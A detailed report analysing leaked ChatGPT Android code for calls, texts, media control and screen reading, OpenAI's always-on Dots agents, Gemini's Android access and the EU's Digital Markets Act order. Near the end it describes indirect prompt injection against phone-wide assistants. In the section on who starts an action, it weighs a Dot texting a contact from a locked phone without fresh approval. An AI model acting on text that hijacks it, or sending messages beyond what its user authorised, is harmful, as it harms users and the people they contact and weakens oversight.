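An Android app that plays audio or video normally publishes a media session, which holds details of what is playing and accepts commands such as pause. Media sessions let a headset button pause almost any music app. Another app can use a software object called a media controller to send commands to the session and receive updates on the track and playback state, according to source code from the Android Open Source Project (2014).

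Android limits which apps can get these controllers. According to Google's *MediaSessionManager*, an app can list other apps' active sessions only if it has notification access or the `MEDIA_CONTENT_CONTROL` permission. The ChatGPT strings mention notification access.

Suppose a user has granted that access, and a song is playing in one app while a podcast is paused in another. The strings and Android's documentation suggest this sequence:

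1. The user says "Pause the music", and the model calls the tool that reads the current players.
2. The ChatGPT app asks Android for the active sessions. Android checks that the app has notification access, then returns a controller for each session, with the most important first.
3. The app tells the model that a song is playing, with pause and skip available, and that a podcast is already paused.
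4. The model chooses the song. The app sends a pause command through that session's controller, and the music app stops playing.
5. The ChatGPT app checks the playback state again to confirm that the song has stopped.

The last step is the least certain. One string refers to a "verified resume", so OpenAI seems to want ChatGPT to check that playback has restarted. Checking a pause too would make sense, but no published string covers that.

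Mehta and AssembleDebug suggest that ChatGPT may be unable to play a particular track if its details aren't visible in notifications. This slightly confuses notifications with the media session, which provides the track details and controls. Android uses notification access to decide whether to trust an app with media control.

### What the media tool would not do

According to the tool's description, "Resume means play the existing session", so ChatGPT could resume the podcast in the example above. If the podcast app had closed and its session had ended, there might be nothing to resume. The tool could not handle a request such as "Play some jazz", because it cannot open an app or choose new music.

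Android itself does not prevent those things. Google has separate guidance for making media apps that Google Assistant can launch and control. OpenAI could also let a plugin choose the music, since ChatGPT's voice mode can already use plugins.

Once it is verified that playback has resumed, the model is supposed to finish without speaking, because speech would interrupt the music and the user can already hear that the request worked. If playback doesn't restart, the instruction doesn't apply, and ChatGPT could explain the problem. It makes sense only for spoken conversations, so OpenAI probably designed the tool with voice in mind.

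### What else notification access exposes

Notification access covers far more than music. According to Google's *NotificationListenerService*, an app with this access can receive new notifications as they arrive and request the ones already on the phone. It can also dismiss or snooze them, and ask Android to change which notifications may interrupt the user. Someone who grants access only to skip songs by voice might also let ChatGPT see message previews, delivery updates and bank alerts.

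Android lets an app with notification access register for updates whenever the list of active media sessions changes. An app could use those updates to build a history of what someone plays. The published description covers only the current players, and there is no evidence that OpenAI plans to keep such a history.

OpenAI could reduce the exposure by limiting which notifications ChatGPT receives. Android sorts notifications into conversations, alerting, ongoing and silent, and a developer can declare types that an app should not receive. Google's documentation lists notification access as a requirement for media control but does not mention these types. ChatGPT might therefore be able to control media without receiving conversation notifications, or even any of the four types. The app's manifest would show whether OpenAI has excluded any types.

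Android may also hide some sensitive content. *Restrict sensitive notifications from untrusted listeners*, a code change in OmniROM, a community-made version of Android, includes a setting that hides sensitive notifications from untrusted apps, and it specifically mentions one-time passcodes. ChatGPT might therefore be unable to read a passcode in a notification even if, as the default assistant, it could read the same passcode in the text message.

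The remaining protection is Google Play's rule that developers may use sensitive data only for purposes the user has agreed to. If a user had agreed only to media control, OpenAI would have to ask again before ChatGPT could summarise their notifications. But Android itself would not prevent the app from reading them.

The request for media control has a "workspace" version, but Android ignores notification access for apps in a work profile, the separate area of a phone that an employer manages. An employee with ChatGPT installed only in that profile could not control media through notification access. It could still work with a company ChatGPT account in the personal part of the phone.

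### Alternatives for media control

Android has other ways to control media, but each has a drawback for ChatGPT:

- **The `MEDIA_CONTENT_CONTROL` permission** gives access to media sessions without notification access. Android reserves it for system software, so an ordinary downloaded app cannot hold it.
- **A session token** lets an app control one particular media session. The media app has to hand over the token itself, so OpenAI would need the cooperation of every music, podcast and video app it wanted to support.
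- **A simulated button press** works like the play/pause button on a headset and does not need notification access. Android decides which session receives it, and ChatGPT could not use it to read the title or choose between two players.

Making ChatGPT the default assistant would not solve the problem either. Android gives the default assistant information about the screen, but according to Google's guide to this feature, it does "not provide media controls".

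Notification access is therefore the practical choice for a downloaded app that needs to identify tracks and control any player. The mismatch comes mainly from Android, which has no separate media permission for ordinary apps. Still, OpenAI could simulate button presses for "pause" and "skip", and request notification access only when a user wants to know what is playing or has several players open. Many users would then not have to grant it, though ChatGPT would be less certain that each command had worked.

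### A fresh reading for every question

The instruction to read the screen again for every new question also applies to follow-ups. Mehta and AssembleDebug also found the phrase "Ask about your screen", probably a button or heading, and an instruction to turn on a setting called "Use screen and app data".

Reading the screen again for each question would prevent some mistakes. Suppose a user looking at Friday's train times asks when the first train leaves, then scrolls to Saturday and asks, "What about this one?" If the model relied on its first reading, it would give Friday's time again. Rereading the screen may make answers slower, but the app doesn't have to record continuously between questions.

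The string refers only to reading what is visible on the screen. Mehta and AssembleDebug think ChatGPT could do this by taking a new screenshot each time, but Android can also supply a screen's text and layout without an image. The string doesn't specify which ChatGPT would receive.

### Three ways for ChatGPT to see the screen

Besides screen sharing and the accessibility feature, which ChatGPT already has, Android offers screen data to the default assistant.

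#### Screen sharing

Screen sharing uses MediaProjection, the part of Android that also handles screen recording and casting to a television. It captures the screen continuously, so ChatGPT can follow what the user is doing as they move between apps. According to Android Authority, continuous capture can slow down other tasks, and the permission dialogues and warnings can be disruptive.

Those interruptions also show the user when sharing begins. A reply in *Optional Live Screen Awareness for ChatGPT*, a discussion on OpenAI's community forum, describes a visible indicator while sharing is active and a way to stop sharing immediately. ChatGPT has no access unless the user has turned sharing on.

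Screen sharing still depends on the outgoing Advanced Voice mode, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*. A tool that reads the screen on request could let ChatGPT answer many of the same questions without a continuous video feed.

#### Accessibility access

Android Authority tried an unreleased version of the accessibility feature. The user turned on "ChatGPT screen help" in Android's accessibility settings, then allowed notifications and conversation bubbles. A floating bubble appeared over other apps. When the user tapped it and asked a question, ChatGPT used only what was on the screen, not the existing chat.

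Some users may have had the feature by 6 June, because the store description for that day's version already mentions the limited release, as shown in APKMirror's *ChatGPT 1.2026.153* (2026). APKMirror's *ChatGPT 1.2026.195* (2026) shows the same wording in mid-July. The description presents the feature as a way to ask about the screen without uploading screenshots.

The screen's contents may still leave the phone. Gadget Hacks' *ChatGPT’s Possible New Android Screen Sharing Method Explained*, written before the limited release, says OpenAI had not explained whether it would process the data on the phone or on its servers. The article also warns that accessibility access could continue after a user taps the bubble. The Android permission stays on until the user turns it off, so it would be up to OpenAI to have the app read the screen only after a tap.

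Some users may be unable to turn it on. Advanced Protection Mode, an optional Android setting for people who need stronger security, can block accessibility access for apps whose main purpose is not accessibility, according to Gadget Hacks.

#### Data for the default assistant

When someone opens the default assistant, Android can give it the text on the screen, the layout and a screenshot. The user controls access to the text and the screenshot in Android's assistant settings.

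Other apps can add information. For example, a music app might pass on details of the current album so that the assistant does not have to work them out from the screen. If an app adds nothing, Android still collects the visible text and layout automatically, unless the app has marked the window as secure.

The `FLAG_SECURE` setting is the main way for an app to keep private content from an assistant. Developers have to set it for each window, including pop-up dialogues. A banking app that protected its account page but not a pop-up could still expose the pop-up. Employers can also block the collection of assistant data in a work profile.

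`FLAG_SECURE` keeps a window out of screen recordings too, but it does not prevent accessibility services from reading the window's text. If it did, blind people could not use many banking apps with a screen reader. Android 14 and later let developers hide selected parts of an app from accessibility services that are not designed for people with disabilities.

| Method | What ChatGPT can receive | What the user must enable | What other apps can block |
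|---|---|---|---|
| Screen sharing | Continuous images of the screen | Sharing, during a voice conversation | Whole windows, with `FLAG_SECURE` |
| Accessibility access | Visible text, buttons and screen details | "ChatGPT screen help", notifications and bubbles | Selected content, on Android 14 or later |
| Default assistant data | Text, layout, a screenshot and extra data from apps | ChatGPT as default assistant, plus access to text and screenshots | Whole windows, with `FLAG_SECURE` |

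### The method behind the November strings

The November strings fit the default assistant method best. This is an inference, because Mehta and AssembleDebug did not publish the code that reads the screen.

The setting name "Use screen and app data" is the clearest clue that ChatGPT may read the screen as the default assistant. The default assistant can receive both what is on the screen and extra data from apps, whereas the other two methods mainly capture what is displayed. The name also differs from "ChatGPT screen help", the accessibility setting that Android Authority found in May. Android Authority has separately described screenshot access in Android's digital assistant settings, which also apply to Gemini.

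Google Play's rules give OpenAI another reason to use this method. Developers must use a narrower alternative to accessibility access when one would work, and Android provides assistant data for this purpose.

There are two reasons for doubt. First, "Use screen and app data" might be a ChatGPT setting rather than an Android one. OpenAI's Mac app already has a similar "Screen context" setting, which lets ChatGPT look at the front window when the user asks. Second, Google's guide describes Android collecting assistant data when the user opens the assistant, but the November tool would read the screen again for every follow-up. ChatGPT would need a way to request fresh data during the conversation, and none of the published strings shows one.

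If the inference is right, users would have to make ChatGPT their default assistant before it could read the screen this way. Users who wanted to keep Gemini as their default could still use screen sharing or, if OpenAI had made it available to them, the accessibility feature.

### Google Play's rules on AI and accessibility access

Google allows AI assistants to use the AccessibilityService API but does not treat them as accessibility tools. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* reserves that category for apps whose main purpose is to help people with disabilities. A general voice assistant does not qualify, even if it helps some people who have difficulty with touchscreens.

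OpenAI therefore has to explain the access inside the app, during normal use, and get the user's active consent. The explanation must cover what data the app accesses and how OpenAI uses or shares it. OpenAI can't combine the explanation with other privacy notices or put it only in the terms of service. It also has to give Google a video of the process and submit a new declaration if it changes how ChatGPT uses the access.

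The app's store listing must also mention that it uses accessibility services. That may be why ChatGPT's description included screen sharing with these services even though only some users could get it.

Google's strictest rule, which concerns AI agents, bars developers from requesting accessibility access for "an app that autonomously initiates, plans, and executes actions or decisions". Google announced this wording in October 2025 as a clarification of its existing rules, and it took effect on 28 January 2026. Google was concerned that such apps could change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls or act without the user's knowledge.

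Simple automation is still allowed if it follows a fixed script written by a person, such as "If Trigger X occurs, perform Action Y". Verified accessibility tools can also act autonomously to help people with disabilities.

ChatGPT now includes agents that plan and carry out tasks, so the ban on "an app" that behaves this way, read literally, might prevent it from using accessibility access at all. However, Google's more detailed guidance prohibits any *use* of the access that enables autonomous action. That would still let ChatGPT use it to answer questions about the screen, and the limited release suggests that Google accepts this.

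ChatGPT could use accessibility access to read a restaurant's booking page and tell the user that a table was free at eight. If the user then said "Book it", ChatGPT could not use that access to plan the remaining steps and tap through them.

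## Dots: an always-on agent with access to the phone

Dots are agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026. They can start work by themselves, whereas in the examples so far ChatGPT acts on the phone because the user has just asked it to. Some of the code found in November suggests that Dots could use the phone too.

### How a Dot works

Each Dot has its own computer and web browser in the cloud, so it can keep working after the user closes ChatGPT. At launch, Dots ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and could connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). A new Dot starts with whatever ChatGPT already remembers about the user, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

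People can give a Dot a goal and let it work out the steps. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago is now on sale for $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

Keverenge describes a launch demonstration in which the Dot takes even more initiative. It detects that the user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two food deliveries with prices. The user picks one, and the Dot prepares the order but waits for approval before placing it.

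### What needs approval and what users can turn off

OpenAI's rules depend on what the Dot is doing:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Background research on the Dot's own initiative | The Dot can use only read-only tools |
| Signing in with a saved login | The user has to give permission |
| Buying something through ChatGPT Wallet, in the US | The user approves every purchase |
| Changing a password | The user has to do it |

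A read-only tool can look something up but not change anything. A Dot could therefore find a cheaper internet plan by itself, but it would need another kind of tool to switch the user to it.

Users can also write Custom Rules, which block particular actions or require approval for them. These rules only help with problems the user thinks of in advance. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a further safeguard, "A separate check before dots act".

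It is unclear how these rules would apply to phone calls and texts. The closest comparison may be how an earlier kind of agent for teams handles email, described in OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026). Users can require those agents to ask before sending an email, but they don't have to. If OpenAI treated texts the same way, some Dots could send them without asking.

Users choose which apps to connect and can pause a Dot at any time. They can watch its work and redirect it in Activity View. The Dot's profile in the redesigned mobile app lists current, background and finished tasks, and users can remove any they no longer need, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

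### From a $100 plan to a $20 plan

At first, Dots on a personal account required ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK could not get them. OpenAI also offered Dots to Business Premium customers, and to Enterprise customers whose administrators turned on a beta.

OpenAI added texting on 28 October and changed the model behind Dots in early November. From 18 November, eligible Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces had Dots by default unless an administrator opted out. Two days later, *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents on its $20 per month Plus* (Dent, 2026) reported a trial with Plus subscribers.

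On 2 December, five days after Android Authority reported the phone strings, OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and extended them to the three European markets it had left out of the Pro launch. Users with personal accounts must still be at least 18. If OpenAI does connect Dots to Android phones, the feature could now reach far more people than it could have in September.

### Texting a Dot is not the same as a Dot texting other people

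Some users can already text their Dot through iMessage or RCS (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent*). The Dot can also text first, for example when a product's price drops, and it can send photos and voice notes (Sood). Texting was still limited to eligible Pro users on 2 December, according to the Japanese news page *dots* (oaoage, 2026).

The user texts with the Dot much as they would with another contact. ChatGPT can't take part in the user's conversations with friends, although the headline of Sood's article, which refers to an "upgrade" to the reader's Google Messages chats, might suggest that it can. Google Messages or Apple's Messages app handles the texts, so the ChatGPT app does not need permission to read or send SMS.

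A Dot that texted other people from the user's number would be a different feature. The ChatGPT app would have to send each message from the user's phone, and the recipient would see it as coming from the user. OpenAI has not released this feature on Android, and the published consent request for texting does not mention Dots.

### The code that links Dots to the phone

#### The "Dot card"

The clearest link to Dots is a string that begins "Use the same Dot card." It directs the user to grant notification access in Android Settings, then "return to that card and tap Connect if prompted". Mehta and AssembleDebug think "Dot" probably refers to OpenAI's agent, and no other meaning seems likely.

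The card may be a panel in the conversation where a Dot asks for access, though that is a guess. Another string contains similar directions but ends with "return to this request to continue" and doesn't mention a Dot. OpenAI seems to have written two sets of directions to the same Android setting, one of them for Dots.

The other published strings connect notification access only with media control. They are good evidence that OpenAI has considered letting Dots control music on the phone, but they aren't evidence either way about calls or texts.

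#### "This workspace"

In three of the consent requests, the app asks the user to allow "this workspace" to place calls, read and send texts, or control media. "Workspace" can mean an individual's account as well as one managed by an employer, since OpenAI's help page advises Plus subscribers who can't find their Dot to check that they are using their "personal workspace".

A third possibility is that "workspace" means the cloud computer where an agent works. OpenAI's safety post has a section headed "A protected workspace for each dot", and its April announcement describes giving agents "a workspace for files, code, tools, and memory". If so, "Allow this workspace to place calls from your phone?" would be a request to give a Dot access to the phone.

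The wording of the strings offers some support. The "Let ChatGPT" versions use "this phone", which is natural for an app running on the phone. All three "workspace" versions use "your phone", which would suit an agent running somewhere else. The ChatGPT request for calls also includes the limit "when you ask", which the workspace request lacks.

These differences may simply reflect where the text appears. The workspace strings are questions, perhaps for a pop-up, while the others read like descriptions in a settings menu. A writer might change "this" to "your" and shorten the text for that reason alone. The link between "this workspace" and Dots is therefore plausible but speculative. The link matters most for texting, because the only published request for that feature is the workspace version.

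#### `useDotAsAssistant`

Mehta and AssembleDebug think this setting might let a user make a particular Dot the phone's digital assistant. Android gives the assistant role to an app, not to an agent inside it, so the user would still have to choose ChatGPT in Android's settings. The app could then open the Dot instead of the usual voice mode when the user pressed the assistant button.

The setting could also be unrelated to that button. OpenAI calls a Dot a "proactive assistant", so the setting might only control whether a Dot answers inside ChatGPT. Users can already speak to a Dot in a voice call or through CarPlay, Apple's system for cars, according to oaoage. Opening one from Android's assistant button would be a modest next step, but the setting's name is the only evidence for it.

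### How a Dot in the cloud could use the phone

A Dot's cloud computer has no SIM card and cannot use Android permissions directly, so it would probably have to send a request over the internet to the ChatGPT app, which would then place the call, send the text or pause the music. OpenAI has not described such a system.

Android would not distinguish between the user's requests and the Dot's. It grants `SEND_SMS` to the whole ChatGPT app, so if a user accepted it to dictate texts, Android would also let the app send texts for a Dot. OpenAI would have to separate the two with its own consent requests. That may be why it wrote separate "ChatGPT" and "workspace" versions of these requests, if the workspace versions do refer to Dots.

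### What Android allows on a locked phone

Android lets the default assistant open over the lock screen without unlocking the phone, but only if the app's developer has declared support for it. The assistant can check whether the phone is locked and ask the user to unlock it before continuing.

The lock screen also keeps most other apps out of view. If ChatGPT prepared a draft in Google Messages, the user would normally have to unlock the phone to see it and tap send. A Dot working in the background would first have to show a notification and wait for the user to tap it, because Android generally prevents background apps from opening a screen on their own.

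However, locking the phone does not suspend the permissions an app already has. An app with `SEND_SMS` can send a text while the phone is locked, and an app with notification access continues to receive notifications. The main exception is after a restart, when most apps can't run until the user has unlocked the phone once.

Android would therefore block the safer method, a draft that the user checks, but allow direct sending. OpenAI would have to add its own restriction to stop ChatGPT or a Dot from sending texts while the phone is locked.

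The `allowedWhileLocked` setting might be part of such a restriction, perhaps as a label that OpenAI attaches to each tool. Pausing a song would be an obvious action to allow, since many phones already have playback buttons on the lock screen. Reading texts aloud would be an obvious one to block, because anyone who picked up the phone could ask to hear them. This is speculation, as is the idea that the setting lets users call up a Dot from a locked phone.

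OpenAI could still ask for approval on a locked phone. Android lets developers put a button such as "Send" in a notification and require the user to unlock the phone before the button works. Approving a message this way would be quicker than opening ChatGPT, and the unlock requirement would prevent someone else from approving it.

### Why it matters who starts the action

A user might pick up the phone and say, "Call Sam Lopez." At another time, the phone might be locked and in the user's bag on a train. A Dot that has been following the journey finds that the train is forty minutes late and texts Marta, who is cooking dinner, to warn her. Both actions might be helpful, and both might use permissions the user has already granted.

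The user chose at that moment to call Sam. Before the Dot texted Marta, the user may only have granted SMS access weeks earlier and told the Dot to keep the evening's plans on track. It is hard to know whether that amounts to consent, since the user might have preferred to ring Marta, or to wait in case the train made up time.

The Dot could ask for approval first, but the user might not see the request until after dinner. OpenAI already accepts that kind of delay in ChatGPT Work, its agent for long tasks. OpenAI says that since August 2026 a new Gmail message has been able to start a task there, and that any action needing approval pauses until the user reviews it. The sender of the email then determines when the work begins, and the user may not know it has started.

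Marta would also have no reason to think an AI had written the text, because it would come from the user's number. If she replied, "Should I start without you?", she would expect the user to answer. According to Keverenge, OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses. That could help people see when they are dealing with an agent, but an SMS from the user's phone would not show this unless the Dot added a note.

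Calls raise this problem less often, since the user does the talking. It also makes less sense for an agent to start a call. If a Dot phoned Marta while the user's phone was in the bag, she would hear the train instead of the user.

The user also has a better chance of stopping an action they started, because they are there when it happens. Activity View would be little help with the text to Marta unless the user happened to be watching, and pausing the Dot afterwards would only prevent another message.

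A standing instruction falls between the two cases. If the user had said that morning, "If my train is late, text Marta the new arrival time," the Dot would still decide when to send the text and would send it from a locked phone, but the user would have chosen the recipient, the reason and most of the content. OpenAI could reasonably let a Dot send that message without asking again, while requiring approval for a text the user hadn't asked for.

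## Gemini's wider access to Android, and the European order to open it

Google says Gemini users can choose whether to allow calls and texts from a locked phone, and OpenAI could offer the same setting in ChatGPT. Other parts of Gemini's access are harder to match because Google also makes Android. In July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to share much of that access with rivals under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on the largest digital platforms.

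### Calls, texts and music in Gemini

Gemini controls the phone through what Google calls Connected Apps. One of these, Phone, makes calls through the default calling app. A user can ask Gemini to call a contact's work number, the nearest hospital or a restaurant it has just recommended. "Call my sister" works if the user has told Gemini who she is. Gemini can't accept or reject incoming calls through this connection, and Google tells users to dial the emergency services themselves.

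By default, Gemini contacts each person through the app it last used to reach them. That could be WhatsApp, which Google says Gemini can use for both calls and messages. None of the published ChatGPT strings mentions WhatsApp.

Gemini sends texts through the default SMS app, according to Google's *Send messages with the Gemini mobile app on Android*. The user can revise the wording first, for instance by asking for an anniversary message as a haiku. Gemini can't text a group. Messages written with it also aren't end-to-end encrypted, a limitation ChatGPT would also face.

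Gemini's connection for texts can't read messages in the messaging app, so Gemini reads them from notifications through another connection called Utilities. Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* gives examples such as reading out everything from Dave, checking a family group and replying to the user's mother. Google was still releasing this feature gradually in spring 2026.

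ChatGPT might be able to find older texts than Gemini can. If OpenAI built what its consent request for texts describes, ChatGPT could find an address that a friend texted last winter. Gemini probably could not, because the notification for that text would be gone.

Gemini can do more with media than ChatGPT's unreleased tool. Besides pausing, resuming and skipping, it can give a song a thumbs up, restart it or return to the previous one. According to Google, it can also start music in YouTube Music or Spotify, while ChatGPT's tool can't choose new music. Utilities also covers volume, screen brightness, the torch, alarms and restarting the phone, none of which appears in the published ChatGPT strings.

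Gemini needs the user's permission for much of this. The user must give the Google app access to the phone for placing calls and to SMS for texts. Gemini can read messages in notifications only if the user turns on notification access for Google, in the same part of Android's settings where other apps appear. A downloaded app can request all of these permissions too, although Google Play restricts SMS and call-log access mainly to default apps.

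Google still has a head start because its app comes preinstalled on most Android phones and it designed the connections to work automatically. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes a wider gap, saying that Gemini has automatic access to dialling and messaging data that rivals can't get through equivalent channels. That fairly describes the built-in connections, but it leaves out the permissions a rival could use as the default assistant.

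### How Gemini uses the screen and other apps

Gemini can also use what is on the screen when the user opens Google's tools with a long press on the home button or navigation handle, according to *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* by Scott Morton (2026), an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Google announced a more ambitious system, Gemini Intelligence, in May 2026. In an example from Engadget's *Gemini Intelligence brings app automation to Android*, Gemini reads a class syllabus in Gmail and puts the required books in a shopping cart.

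Tasks like that can depend on screen automation, where an assistant operates another app by imitating a user's taps and typing. Gemini runs the app in a separate virtual window on the phone, so the user can do other things meanwhile. Google says the user starts each task and can watch it, take over or stop it from a notification. In one of Google's illustrations, Gemini prepares a DoorDash order and the user has to open the app to complete it.

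Far fewer people can use this than can ask Gemini to make a call. Google (2026) introduced it to developers in February as an early preview for selected food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps. In June it was still a beta for adults in the US and Korea with a Pixel 10 or Galaxy S26, according to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*. In Korea, it worked only on the Galaxy S26.

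The table compares Gemini with ChatGPT. The Gemini column is based mostly on help pages from April to June 2026, so newer features may be missing. The last column lists features described in the November strings, none of which OpenAI has released.

| Ability | Gemini | ChatGPT today | ChatGPT's unreleased code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place calls | Yes, through the default phone app or WhatsApp | No | Consent requests for calls from the phone |
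| Use recent calls | Optional, to help reach the right person | No | Consent request covering numbers and saved names |
| Send texts | Yes, through the default SMS app or WhatsApp | Not from the user's number | Consent request for sending texts |
| Read texts | From notifications, in a gradual release | No | Consent request for reading texts on the phone |
| Control media | Pause, resume, skip and more; can start music in some apps | No | Pause, resume or skip, but not choose new music |
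| Read the screen | Yes | Screen sharing for some users; accessibility reading in a limited release | A tool that reads the screen again for each question |
| Operate other apps | Beta for selected apps, phones and countries | No | Nothing in the published strings |
| Wake to a spoken phrase | "Hey Google" | No | Nothing in the published strings |
| Call or text from a locked phone | Yes, if the user allows it | No | Unclear; a setting is named `allowedWhileLocked` |

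Gemini's rivals Claude and Perplexity also have limited access, like ChatGPT. All three run inside app sandboxes, according to *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* by Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), two Google security executives. A sandbox is a barrier Android puts around each app to keep it from other apps' data. Phone makers can give an assistant deeper access through a partnership, after vetting its developer.

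Neither the two executives nor the Commission gives an example of a downloaded assistant that already places calls or sends texts by itself. The argument that ChatGPT could do so therefore depends on Android's permissions and Google Play's rules, which this report has not tested against a rival's working product.

### The channels Google largely keeps for itself

The gap is wider for features that don't depend on ordinary permissions. According to *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the European Commission's explanation of its order, many of Android's key features for assistants are "almost exclusively available to Gemini". Four of them matter most when comparing Gemini with ChatGPT.

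**Hotword detection** works even when the screen is off. The phone listens continuously for "Hey Google" on a dedicated processor, according to Scott Morton, and Google has blocked other companies from using this method.

**Centralised app data** lets an assistant search information from different apps in one place. Apps can choose to share information by storing it in AppSearch, a searchable database on the phone. An assistant with access could find a flight number from an email when the user's partner asks for it in a chat.

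Scott Morton explains that Google ties AppSearch to the default assistant role, so no rival can use it at the same time as Gemini. ChatGPT might be able to use it by replacing Gemini as the default. The "app data" in the November setting "Use screen and app data" could therefore also refer to data from AppSearch, though no published string mentions AppSearch.

**App Functions** are actions that an app's developer offers to assistants, such as "send a message" or "create a note". The assistant finds a suitable action, supplies the details and asks Android to run it. To text Priya, the assistant would supply her number and the wording, and the messaging app would send the text. The assistant doesn't need to find the right button on the screen.

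**Screen automation** is useful when an app offers no suitable action. Android provides it through a system called Computer Control, which Google reserves for its own services. In the Commission's example, an assistant opens the user's shopping list in the background, reads it, and orders each item in a supermarket's app. The supermarket doesn't have to change its app, but the assistant has to interpret screens designed for people, so it might fail when a page is redesigned.

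Computer Control gives Gemini a way to tap through tasks such as a restaurant booking, which Google Play's accessibility rules bar ChatGPT from doing.

### What the Commission ordered

Under Article 6(7) of the DMA, the largest platforms, called "gatekeepers", must give other companies free and effective access to the operating-system features that their own services use. On 27 January 2026, the Commission began working out what this meant for AI on Android. It published draft measures in April and adopted its final decision on 16 July.

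The decision is legally binding, but it does not find that Google broke the law. The procedure only specifies how a company must comply, so it can't lead to a fine by itself, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

The order covers 11 features in four groups: ways to open an assistant, information about what the user is doing, actions in apps and Android, and the phone's computing resources. Several relate closely to the abilities found in the ChatGPT code:

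- Assistants must be able to use actions in eight Google apps, including Phone and Messages. The others are Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps and YouTube.
- They must be able to interact with playing media and change settings such as brightness, Bluetooth and "do not disturb".
- They must get the same live data as Google's services from the screen, microphone, camera and speakers, with the same conditions for user consent.
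- They must be able to work in the background on the same terms as Google's apps, including when the user isn't using the phone.

Google can't charge for this access or require an assistant to be the default. It also can't make rivals' users go through unnecessarily cumbersome settings. The order applies to Android phones from every manufacturer. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features for its own services, it must give rivals that function at the same time.

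Google has to make these changes in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It must also let several assistants listen for their own phrases at once in Android 19, by 1 August 2028 at the latest. A user could then say one phrase for ChatGPT and another for Gemini without changing any settings.

### Certification for the five restricted features

Google may limit five of the features to assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards. These are App Functions and similar app actions, screen automation, control of Android's settings and media, centralised app data, and "context-aware intelligence". The last lets an assistant make unprompted suggestions based on things like location and what is on the screen.

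OpenAI would therefore need certification to rely on the order to have ChatGPT act in Google's Phone and Messages apps or control media. It would not need it to have ChatGPT open from the home button, listen for a hotword or receive live screen data.

| Date | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft terms for the certification scheme, for comment |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final terms and start accepting applications |
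| Within four weeks of each application | Have the assessment completed |
| 1 August 2027 | Make the features available, if Android 18 has not already done so |

If OpenAI applied on the first day, it should have an answer by the end of May, about two months before the final deadline. Both Google and independent certifiers will be able to assess assistants, and neither may add commercial requirements.

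According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, the criteria require an assistant to have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it act on what a user wants, and to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Its developer must also keep up with new AI vulnerabilities. A leading company such as OpenAI could probably meet the reasoning requirement easily, but the security criterion leaves much more to the assessor's judgement.

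According to the same analysis, 12 of the 13 features in the April draft remain in the decision, and proactive suggestions were removed. The Commission counts 11, but it now describes proactive suggestions as part of context-aware intelligence, and access to Google's own apps as part of app actions. The two features appear to have been merged into others, so the lower count doesn't mean that rivals lost them.

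### The case for opening Android

The Commission begins by noting that about 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. Google can put Gemini in front of these users and give it access that rivals lack. If ChatGPT has a better model but can't act in their apps, people may still choose Gemini for everyday tasks.

Scott Morton compares this with Google's rise in search. Google paid phone makers, browsers and mobile networks tens of billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default. Rivals lost the queries they needed to improve their own products. American and European authorities spent more than a decade on the problem, largely without success. She fears that the AI market could also "tip", with one company getting so far ahead that others can no longer catch up. An assistant with more users could learn more from their requests, and a rival could reach most people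 only on the one phone they carry.

Scott Morton was writing about the April draft, but this argument applies equally to the final decision. She accepts that competition in AI is arguably stronger now than when Google made its early search deals. ChatGPT's popularity supports that view, since people have chosen it without this access. But its popularity doesn't show that competition is strong for phone tasks. Someone may prefer ChatGPT for a long conversation and still use Gemini in the car because Gemini can call home.

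Tech Policy Press, which publishes commentary on technology and democracy, argues that equal access could lead to a wider variety of assistants, including ones that focus on privacy, suit children or run entirely on the phone. These products would have to compete with a built-in assistant, so good access to Android could matter even more to a small company than to OpenAI.

Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a critical blog post, doubts that rivals will use the access at all. Apple built tools to let other companies' browser engines run on iPhones in the EU, but no company has released one. The post says AI companies will most likely make a similar decision not to build features just for Android users in Europe. It also raises the possibility that Google will remove Gemini's deep integration in the EU so that there is less to share, though it questions whether the order would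 permit this.

The browser comparison is useful but imperfect, because building a new browser engine for one region is a large project, while OpenAI already seems to be building calling, texting and media tools for ChatGPT. It might only have to connect some of them to a different Android channel in Europe. Whether that is worth the effort depends partly on how difficult Google makes certification.

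### Google's security objections

Google argues in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that assistants already have safe access to Android, with phone makers helping to vet them. It says the order would give outside apps powerful permissions without those checks.

Kleidermacher and Liderman argue that an assistant that can act across a phone is a valuable target, because an attacker who tricks it may be able to use everything it can reach. They mention indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the assistant reads, such as a web page. Standards for protecting AI agents are still at an early stage, so certifiers may not know what to test.

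They also complain that the certification scheme doesn't cover live data from the microphone, camera and screen, which malware makers would also want. Their other complaint is that the order requires a way for users to bypass certification and give any app powers such as screen automation. They call such loopholes "a gift to scammers", who often persuade people to hand over access.

The bypass is a serious concern because a scammer on the phone could talk a frightened customer through the settings to skip certification. The Commission's public explanation doesn't mention the bypass, so it is hard to tell what warnings or delays Google could attach to it. But an outright ban on uncertified apps would stop people from choosing an experimental assistant for their own phone.

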